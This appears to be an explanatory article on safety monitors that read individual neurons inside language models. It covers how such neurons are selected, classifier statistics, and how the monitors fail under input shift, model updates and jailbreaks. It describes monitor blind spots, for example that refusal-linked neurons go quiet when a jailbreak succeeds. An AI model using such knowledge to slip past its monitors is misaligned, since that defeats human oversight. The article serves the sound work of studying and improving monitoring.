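# Safety classifiers built from a language model's neurons, and how they hold up when inputs or the model change

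## What is a neuron-level safety monitor?

A neuron-level safety monitor is a program that reads the outputs of selected neurons inside a language model while the model processes a text. It turns those outputs into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. Its builders choose neurons that tend to respond to some kind of harmful material, such as instructions for breaking into computers or encouragement of self-harm. Unlike an ordinary content filter, which reads only the text, the monitor uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Running one therefore requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer or someone hosting a model with downloadable weights has.

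Neuron-level safety monitoring depends on one neuron's output having a meaning that a person can name, an assumption most interpretability researchers rejected for several years. It also depends on that meaning staying the same when users write in new ways or the developer changes the model.

### Where a neuron sits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the arithmetic as a running sum. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it:

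new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part, also called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

Neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward part. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in several of the studies below, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. In most recent models they are "gated", and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what each one does. In slightly different letters, the neuron computes one number, its activation:

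a = SiLU(g·x) (u·x)

Here x is the vector that the feed-forward part reads from the residual stream, g and u are two of the neuron's lists of weights, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z), which Gerstner and Schütze call Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector w, a third list of weights, by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Since w is fixed after training, only a varies from token to token.

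Suppose g·x is 3 and u·x is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7. If g·x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about −0.3. If g·x is 3 but u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts as much of its output vector as it added in the first case.

The sign of a neuron's activation a does not settle what the neuron was responding to, which matters if a is used as an alarm signal. Gerstner and Schütze sorted the activations of one neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B by the signs of g·x and u·x. When both were positive, the text showed no obvious pattern. When both were negative, which also gives a positive activation, the strongest cases clustered at places where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". In the most common combination, at 67.7% of cases, the gate was open (positive g·x) and u·x was negative,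 which gives a negative activation. The next word in these cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". A monitor that logged only this neuron's largest positive activations would have missed all of them.

### Neurons, learned features and directions

A monitor can read things besides neurons, and most current interpretability tools do, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Their work came from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic.

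One alternative is the learned feature. Researchers train a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, on the language model's activations. The autoencoder multiplies an activation vector by a large matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and approximates the original vector from the few entries that remain above zero. Each entry is a feature, and there are typically many times more features than numbers in the original vector. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

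The other alternative is a direction across all the activations at one point in the model. A linear probe computes v·r + b, where r is, for example, the whole residual stream and v is a list of weights. The builder fits these weights to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and every coordinate of r can contribute to the result.

A single neuron is a special case of such a direction. A probe that uses all the neurons in a layer could put its entire weight on one of them, so with enough labelled data it should do at least as well as that neuron on inputs like its training data. The main advantages of using a single neuron are that it requires no training and that a person can look up the passages on which it is most active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword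 search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Directions can also be hard to interpret. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths was used to add it to the model's activations. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when summed, steered towards an unrelated one. These experiments concern changing a model's behaviour rather than reading it, and Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well. Still, the results are a reason for caution about inferring that a model is representing a concept because a probe for it scores high.

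### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a developer wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. That is a harm category, a class of content or requests that a written policy names. The monitor gives each request one number, for instance the highest activation of a chosen neuron on any of the request's tokens. Nine test requests receive these made-up scores:

| Requests | Scores |
|---|---|
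| Harmful (4) | 9, 8, 5, 3 |
| Harmless (5) | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, the monitor flags two of the four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 50% and its false-positive rate is 0%. At a threshold of 4.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests, but also the harmless one that scored 6, perhaps a student's question about how a famous computer worm spread. The detection rate is then 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. Each pair of rates is an operating point. The student's question is a hard negative, a harmless request similar in content to harmful ones.

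AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

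A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the lower threshold produces about 75 correct alarms and almost 20,000 false ones per 100,000 requests. A study that reports only AUROC therefore leaves out much of what an operator needs to know.

### Two ways for a monitor to go wrong

Builders choose neurons and thresholds on one set of texts and one version of a model, and both can change.

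Input shift is a difference between the inputs a monitor receives in use and those used to build it. The developer may have tested on short English questions, while users write in Vietnamese, paste in long code files or disguise what they want. The neuron's weights g, u and w stay the same, but the input x changes, so harmful requests may produce activations below the threshold.

A model update is any change to the model's weights or numerical precision. Examples include fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. After an update, the same sentence can produce a different x because earlier layers have changed, and the neuron's own g and u may have changed too. A frozen monitor still applies its old weights and threshold.

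Changes in the inputs and changes in the model can be tested separately by varying one and holding the other fixed. In practice they often happen together, since a new version of a model tends to attract new uses. Model updates also affect the three kinds of unit somewhat differently. A probe and an autoencoder sit outside the model and keep weights fitted to its old activations. A neuron's reading weights are part of the model, so they change with it, though it is not obvious in advance whether that is an advantage.

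### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons were the first units people used to interpret deep networks, and some early results were encouraging. But researchers kept finding neurons that responded to things with no apparent connection. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Language models had such neurons too. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared a neuron that responded to French text with one that responded to six unrelated word sequences.

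Polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, causes false alarms in a monitor. If a monitor relied on a neuron that responds to both malware and Korean, it would flag harmless Korean text.

Superposition was the leading explanation for why several concepts share a neuron. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons could therefore give each concept a direction that spans many neurons, with a little interference between them. On this account, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time is hopeless. Researchers responded by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

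Measurements at the time also suggested that few neurons were interpretable. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 on the researchers' rubric, and that an OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Why some came back

Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks of learned features: an autoencoder only approximates the model and leaves part of it unexplained, its features can split or absorb one another, and applying it throughout a model's training takes extra computation. They also argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the feed-forward part's output, which mixes the contributions of all neurons. Arora and colleagues instead measured the activations before that mixing. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B,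 they needed about one-hundredth as many units to account for the model's behaviour as with the mixed outputs. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, around 200 neurons were nearly enough, so neurons did about as well as learned features.

Cammarata's essay made a much broader claim. It estimated, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job at each sign still counts as clean. The essay explains most apparent polysemanticity as growth by association, which can look arbitrary when only the final mixture is seen. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

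Cammarata calls the essay informal and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations. The second point matters more for a monitor. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so a monitor with a low threshold would flag those too.

A more systematic companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%. The experts' neurons therefore affect the output mostly when they are strongly active, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

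Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

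The 95% figure is impressive, but random text makes for an easy test. A description such as "computer intrusion" will separate a hacking tutorial from a recipe, but a monitor has to separate the tutorial from a hard negative, such as a system administrator's incident report, which covers the same subject but is harmless.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check of the sparsity result, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, had to keep far more of them, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The share falls with size, but the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even in the model Goodfire tested, the share kept is about 18% rather than 7.8% if the count includes an always-on expert that Goodfire had left untouched. These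 results weaken the general claim that neural networks are sparse more than they weaken the case for monitors, which need a few neurons whose strong activations track harm and can work while many others are active.

Shone and Dunlap approached the dispute by studying what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the J-lens (Jacobian lens), which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

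This finding is compatible with the older observations because it concerns what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not which texts activate it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John, the fourth Gospel's author, and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its output is consistent, but a detector depends on the texts that activate the neuron, and these are as mixed as those for any neuron described in 2023.

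Researchers still disagree about superposition and whether neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a note that Anthropic published in August, assumes that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, it favours reading neurons over reading residual-stream directions, though Linsefors presents it as a current belief rather than a result.

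The quality of descriptions also varies between studies. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a model designed so that few neurons are active at once. Descriptions of its neurons classified held-out passages with 86.6% accuracy, a 43% relative improvement over an ordinary model of equal loss. That implies only about 61% accuracy for the ordinary model's neurons, where guessing gives 50%. The describer was GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model that worked from example passages, whereas Goodfire's agents could run experiments. Some of the gap between the studies is probably due to the describer rather than the neurons.

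### A clear description is not a harm category

Even if Goodfire is right about nearly everything, a developer cannot simply look up the "cyberattack neuron". A company's usage policy classifies uses by their consequences and the intentions behind them. Training gives neurons whatever roles help the model predict the next token, and does nothing to match those roles to the policy's categories.

*DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small model, Gemma 3 270M, that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. A single description of the neuron still predicted its activity fairly well, with a score of 0.79. These three subjects are among the main concerns of safety policies, but the neuron would presumably also respond to a lot of ordinary homework in all of them. Another neuron scored 0.93 although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

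Other categories are likely to be too broad for one neuron. "Cyberattacks" covers phishing emails, malware and stolen passwords, and a neuron for any one of these would miss the rest. A monitor could use a group of neurons instead, and there is some evidence that models themselves rely on groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups that recur across prompts and that the model depends on. For example, six neurons in six different layers make it choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". These neurons are largely redundant, so removing one does almost nothing, but removing several disrupts the prediction. However, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for even one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. Shilov and colleagues attribute the rest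 partly to computations that really are spread out and partly to the limits of their search. The groups they describe handle grammar, formatting, copying and arithmetic, which are quite different from deciding whether a request is dangerous.

A neuron that behaves predictably on encyclopedia text may behave quite differently when someone is trying to hide what they are asking for. Shilov and colleagues used text mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on and called for tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and on other malicious prompts.

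## How are the neurons for a harm category found?

Someone building a monitor for cyberattacks has to pick a few neurons out of several hundred thousand. Most researchers start from examples. They run harmful and harmless text through a model and keep the neurons whose activations differ between the two. Others look for neurons whose apparent meaning matches the policy. The example-based methods below come from work on making models refuse harmful requests more reliably, so the neurons they select do not always suit a monitor.

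### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activations change when a model is trained for safety. They taught three older open models, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b, to follow instructions, then trained each one further on pairs of safer and less safe answers. The training only multiplied neurons' activations by learned factors and didn't change the weights g, u and w, so each neuron could be compared between the two versions of a model.

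The comparison uses 200 prompts. The version without safety training writes an answer to each one, and both versions then read the same prompts and answers. For every neuron, Chen and colleagues computed a change score over about 40,000 tokens of answers:

change score = √(average of (a_after − a_before)²)

If safety training raises a neuron's activation by 0.5 on half the tokens and leaves it unchanged on the others, the score is √0.125, or about 0.35. The method ranks all the model's neurons by how much their activations changed.

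A high score does not show that a neuron matters for safety, so Chen and colleagues added a causal test called activation patching. The version of the model without safety training writes a new answer. At each token, the researchers run the safety-trained version on the same text and copy the activations of the chosen neurons into the version writing the answer. A separate model scores how harmful the answers are. If the answers become safer, the chosen neurons had some influence.

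Copying the top 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's score. That was 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7b, 4.4% in Mistral-7b and 2.9% in Gemma-7b. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect. The 90% figure appears to compare final scores, which slightly overstates the effect on Gemma. Copying moved Gemma's score from −8.2 to −12.6, where lower is safer. The safety-trained version scored −13.6, so copying closed about 81% of the gap.

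This is good evidence that the 20,000 neurons can jointly change how the model answers, but much weaker evidence that any one of them responds to harmful text. When Chen and colleagues looked up which words the top neurons in Llama2-7b promote, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, and nothing related to safety. A person could not have picked these neurons from those words. The method also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which outsiders often lack.

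### Safety and helpfulness share neurons

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with models trained for helpfulness instead of harmlessness, and about 15,000 of the neurons they found matched those from the original search. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama2-7b would share only about 1,100. Training on reasoning or information extraction changed a noticeably different set, so the shared neurons are not simply those that change under any training.

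Chen and colleagues then patched the shared neurons by copying their activations from one version of a model into another. Patching the harmless version of Llama2-7b with activations from the helpful version made its answers more helpful (by 9.3 points on a reward model's scale) and less safe (by 9.7 points on the cost scale). Patching in the other direction made the helpful version safer and less helpful. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions, though Gemma changed less. The researchers conclude that helpfulness and safety require different activations from the same neurons, and that this explains why safety training often makes models less helpful.

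The overlap means that a neuron can be important for safety and still be active during ordinary requests, so a monitor that relied on one such neuron would probably produce many false positives. A classifier that reads many of the shared neurons together might still work, since their activations differ between the two kinds of training.

### Reading the weights of a probe

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, need only one version of the model, but they do need labelled prompts. Their harmful prompts come from three public collections, and they match these with an equal number of harmless ones from a set of reasoning questions. The selection then has four steps:

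1. Run each prompt through the model and record every neuron's highest value on any token. An average over all tokens could dilute a strong response to a few telling words.
2. For each layer, train a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts using these values. The probe gives every neuron a weight.
3. Standardize the weights within the layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
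4. Keep neurons whose original weight is positive and whose standardized weight exceeds a cutoff, 3 in the main setting.

Suppose the weights in a layer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A neuron with a weight of 0.07 has a standardized weight of 3.5, so it passes. A neuron with a weight of −0.09 fails because its activation is evidence that a prompt is harmless, even though the probe relies on it more.

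A cutoff of 3 only compares a neuron with others in its layer, so it isn't a strict significance test. A layer that carried no information about harm could still contribute a few neurons with unusually large weights.

The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the probe can give all the weight to one or split it between both without changing its predictions. With thousands of neurons per layer, there are many ways to shift weight like this. Behrouzi and colleagues measured the effect by retraining with different random seeds and dividing the number of neurons chosen in both runs by the number chosen in either. This overlap averaged 76.8% over ten models and ranged from 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the differences mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the cutoff, which seems plausible.

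Switching between two collections of harmful prompts changed the selected neurons less, with an average overlap of 90.2%. Behrouzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general. However, the harmless prompts stayed the same in this comparison, so a neuron that separates reasoning problems from "how do I" questions would also be selected both times.

*NeST* retrains the selected neurons so that the model refuses more attacks. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 44.5% to 1.1% on average. But retraining changes what the neurons do, so this result does not show that they were good detectors beforehand.

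### Chance findings among 442,368 candidates

Searching through so many neurons makes it easy to find some that look useful by luck. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 total, according to *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues them. If a builder tested whether each neuron responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts, using a 1% significance level, about 4,400 would pass even if none had anything to do with harm.

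Suppose 1,000 neurons respond to harm and the test finds them all. The test also selects about 4,400 neurons that don't respond to harm, so roughly four in five of the selected neurons are false positives.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. The builder sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of α·k/m, where α is the tolerated share of false finds. The builder then keeps every neuron up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. If α = 0.05 and 1,000 real neurons have very small p-values, the limit for the last neuron kept is about 0.00012. About 52 useless neurons also pass, or 5% of all neurons kept.

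Ranking neurons by AUROC can also select neurons that score well only by chance. With 200 prompts of each kind, a useless neuron will usually score within a few hundredths of 0.5, but the highest score among 442,368 independent useless neurons would be about 0.63. With only 20 prompts of each kind, the highest would be about 0.9, which would normally indicate an excellent detector. Real neurons are not independent, so these figures are approximate, but a builder should always rescore the chosen neurons on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

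### Screening neurons one at a time

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, built their selection around this problem. They use 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection, 200 ordinary instructions from a set called Alpaca, and 200 exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each neuron they record the value on the last token of each prompt. Then they filter:

1. The neuron's mean on harmful prompts must be higher than its mean on ordinary instructions.
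2. The difference must pass a Welch t-test, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied across all layers at α = 0.05. The test statistic is the difference in means divided by √(s_h²/n_h + s_s²/n_s), where s_h and s_s are the standard deviations for harmful and ordinary prompts and n_h and n_s are the numbers of prompts.
3. The neuron must not respond strongly to exam questions. Zhao and colleagues compute ρ = (exam mean − ordinary mean)/(harmful mean − ordinary mean) and discard neurons with ρ above 0.5.
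4. They rank the remaining neurons by AUROC and keep a fixed number, usually 1,000 or 2,500.

The third step is meant to remove neurons that are important for everything the model does. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on harmful prompts, 1 on ordinary instructions and 3 on exam questions. Its ρ is 2/3, so the filter removes it. If it averaged 1.5 on exam questions, ρ would be about 0.17 and it would stay. Since ρ uses an average over all the exam questions, a neuron that responded only to the few about computer security would probably stay too, even though those are the hard negatives that a cyberattack monitor most needs to handle.

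The significance test probably matters less in choosing neurons than the procedure's name suggests. Zhao and colleagues note that harmful and ordinary prompts produce different distributions on almost every neuron, so they rank neurons by AUROC and keep a fixed number. With 200 prompts per group, a neuron whose mean activation differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation has a test statistic of 2, roughly enough for significance at the 5% level in a single test. If its activations follow a bell curve, its AUROC is about 0.56, which would make it nearly useless as a detector.

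The test also can't show why the two groups differ. HarmBench and Alpaca prompts may differ in length, tone and subject as well as in harmfulness. The procedure controls how many neurons pass by chance, but it doesn't exclude neurons that consistently respond to a difference in style.

Zhao and colleagues compared *Tripwire*'s selection of neurons with a probe-based one similar to that of *NeST*. They held the chosen neurons at their average value for harmful prompts, which pushes the model towards refusing, and measured how often attacks succeeded and how good ordinary answers were. In Llama-3.1-8B, answer quality fell from 6.60 to 4.08 on a ten-point scale with the 10,811 neurons the probe selected, and to 5.22 with 1,000 neurons from *Tripwire*. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less in both cases.

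Part of that advantage comes from changing fewer neurons. In Llama-2-7B, where the two sets were closer in size, the difference in quality nearly disappeared, with scores of 4.23 for 3,589 probe-selected neurons and 4.31 for 2,503 from *Tripwire*. *Tripwire* stopped more attacks but also refused more harmless requests, 15.0% compared with 8.8% for the probe-selected neurons.

*NeST* and *Tripwire* use "neuron" in a slightly different sense from the one used so far. They record the two inputs to a gated neuron, g·x and u·x, as separate candidates, before the model multiplies them together. Qwen2.5-7B therefore has 1,060,864 candidates, twice its number of neurons. A monitor can read g·x directly, but results for g·x or u·x alone may not hold for whole neurons, because a selected g·x can be large while u·x is zero, which makes the neuron's activation zero.

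### Choosing neurons by what they mean

Shone and Dunlap select neurons without any labelled prompts. For each neuron, they use the passages on which it is most active, an automatically written description, and a J-lens readout of the concepts its output vector adds. Either a Claude agent goes through this material and chooses neurons for a concept, or a similarity search finds the closest matches. The builder can inspect the selected neurons before running the monitor.

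The descriptions take little compute to produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model with only 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, they were about as good as a human expert's. Someone building a classifier can search them for "malware" or "phishing" in a few seconds.

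Automated descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. The neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel author and the password cracker has an automated description that does not mention John, as Shone and Dunlap point out. Its output vector does show the link to "John", but someone who read the vector without checking the sign of the activation would get the meaning backwards. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

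Searching descriptions can also turn up a neuron by chance, because a similarity search always returns a closest match, even if the model has no neuron for the concept. One way to check a match is to write new text that fits the description and see whether the neuron activates. Tigges and colleagues had a model write passages from neurons' descriptions, and the passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. For a monitor, it would be at least as useful to write harmless passages on the same subject and check that the neuron doesn't activate.

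### Detecting harm and driving refusal

A neuron detects harm if its activation is reliably higher on harmful text, and it drives refusal if changing its activation changes whether the model refuses. The same neuron could do both, but a monitor needs neurons that detect harm and may work less well if they also drive refusal.

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model answers a harmful request, so the neurons that normally produce a refusal are probably not very active. A monitor that relies on those neurons would miss the jailbreak. It would also raise false alarms whenever the model refused a harmless request.

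Zhao and colleagues conjecture that their neurons both flag a request as harmful and, through sustained activity, cause the refusal. In support, they cite earlier work in which removing fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer broke a model's refusals. In their own experiment, holding 2,500 selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at their average activation on harmful inputs cut successful attacks from 33.1% to 0.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 31.3%. This shows that the group can cause refusals, but not that each neuron does both, since a group in which some neurons only detect harm and others only drive refusal would give the same result.

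There is some evidence that models separate detecting harm from refusing, though it comes from learned features, not neurons. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%. They traced the drop to "harm detection" features that interacted with a "refusal" feature and drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. It is still unclear whether individual neurons divide the work in the same way.

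The choice of token probably affects which neurons a method finds. *Tripwire* uses activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, where neurons that prepare a refusal are likely to be active. *NeST* takes the maximum over all tokens, so a neuron can also qualify by responding to a single word such as "bomb". Chen and colleagues compared activations during the answer itself, so their list should include more neurons that shape what the model writes.

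A builder could distinguish neurons that detect harm from refusal neurons by testing them on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Detecting neurons should be active on the harmful requests and quiet on the harmless ones, and refusal neurons should do the opposite. *NeST* and *Tripwire* label their selection prompts only by whether the request is harmful. An aligned model refuses most plainly harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal are mostly confounded in their data.

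Causal tests alone cannot settle whether a neuron is a good detector. *Neuron Persona Library* reports an extreme test in which researchers pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model who it was. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus. This gives evidence about the neuron's effect on output, but the neuron might respond to very little text about smallpox. Many of the pushes were also as large as the residual stream itself, and at high strengths about a third of replies changed when the researchers changed only how they batched the prompts.

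### One category or harm in general

Little of this work tests single harm categories. Chen and colleagues, *NeST* and *Tripwire* all pool many kinds of harmful request and look for neurons that separate the whole pool from harmless text. Behrouzi and colleagues group their neurons by how similarly they respond to prompts, and suggest that some may specialize in certain kinds of prompt. However, they use the groups for retraining and do not match them to categories such as fraud or self-harm.

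Ranking neurons on harmful prompts pooled across categories puts category-specific neurons at a disadvantage. HarmBench has seven categories of harmful behaviour. If each makes up a seventh of the harmful prompts, a neuron that detects cyberattacks perfectly but is no better than chance on the other six categories has a pooled AUROC of 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.5, or about 0.57. Vaguer neurons that respond a little to everything harmful could easily score 0.8 and rank far above it. A method that keeps the top 1,000 neurons by AUROC would then discard the neuron that a cyberattack monitor should use.

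A builder can rerun the same screening with only one category as the harmful class, but the comparison set also has to change. If the category is hacking and the comparison set contains only recipes and travel questions, the screening will still favour neurons that respond to harm in general or to computers. The set needs other kinds of harmful request to rule out the first group and harmless text about computer security to rule out the second. Dividing 200 harmful prompts among seven categories also leaves fewer than 30 for each, which makes neurons much more likely to pass the screening by chance, so the builder will usually have to collect more examples.

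Shone and Dunlap's approach is better suited to named categories, since a search can start from "malware" as easily as from "harm". They also used a cybersecurity-only benchmark to study models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, but the aim was to find out whether the knowledge was gone. Anthropic's 2024 work on bioweapons classifiers is an earlier single-category example. It used learned features, and the researchers found that classifiers on raw activations were a strong baseline that might be preferable where accuracy matters most.

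## How well do neurons classify harm compared with other internal signals?

The simplest way to classify harm with neurons is to set a threshold on one neuron's activation. Builders can also use a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, or write logical rules that combine several detectors. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually outperform neurons, but part of that gap probably comes from the labels rather than the neurons.

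### From activations to a decision

Suppose one neuron responds to malware and another to requests for instructions. The builder scores a text by each neuron's highest activation on any token. A request to write a virus scores 6 on the malware neuron and 4 on the instructions neuron, while a system administrator's incident report scores 6 and 0.5. No threshold on the malware neuron can separate these texts, because both score 6 on it.

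A weighted sum can. Logistic regression turns the scores s₁ to s_k of k neurons into an estimated probability of harm, p:

z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant b of −6, the virus request has z = 0.8 and p of about 0.69. The incident report has z = −0.95 and p of about 0.28, so a threshold of 0.5 now separates the two. Weights can also be negative, so high activity in a neuron that responds to news reporting, for example, could count as evidence against harm.

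The builder finds b and the weights from n labelled texts, where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, by minimizing

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_k|)

The first part is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The second part, called an L1 penalty, makes the regression sparse. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the first part by more than λ per unit of weight, so with a large λ only a few neurons have nonzero weights. Another option is to fix the number of neurons, k, in advance. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used such classifiers, including ones with a single neuron (k = 1).

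Rules replace the sum with AND, OR and NOT. A rule might flag a text only if the malware neuron exceeds 4 and the instructions neuron exceeds 2. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones. If the two were independent, both would hold for 81% of harmful texts and only 1% of harmless ones. In practice, a harmless programming exercise may well meet both conditions, so the false-positive rate would fall by less.

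### Results for neuron classifiers

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations of 1,500 of the safety neurons they had found. It used the activations at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the model's answer would be harmful. The labels came from a separate model that scores answers for harm. The classifier was trained on one collection of prompts, BeaverTails, and averaged 79.4% accuracy on other collections.

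That figure is hard to interpret because all the collections consist of prompts for testing a model's safety, which don't resemble ordinary traffic. Accuracy also depends on the share of harmful answers in a collection. If 70% were harmful, a classifier that always predicted harm would be right 70% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also used a detector of this kind to block answers from several versions of Mistral before the model wrote them. The remaining answers were safer on average, even for the version that already had safety training. But this average leaves out the blocked answers, so it doesn't show how many of them would have been harmless.

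*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B performed almost as well as Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model, on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. The neuron reached an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.975 for Llama Guard 3, and matched that model's accuracy of 90.2% at the neuron's best threshold. Because that threshold was picked for the best result, it would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts. The test covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show whether one neuron could do as well for a single category such as cyberattacks.

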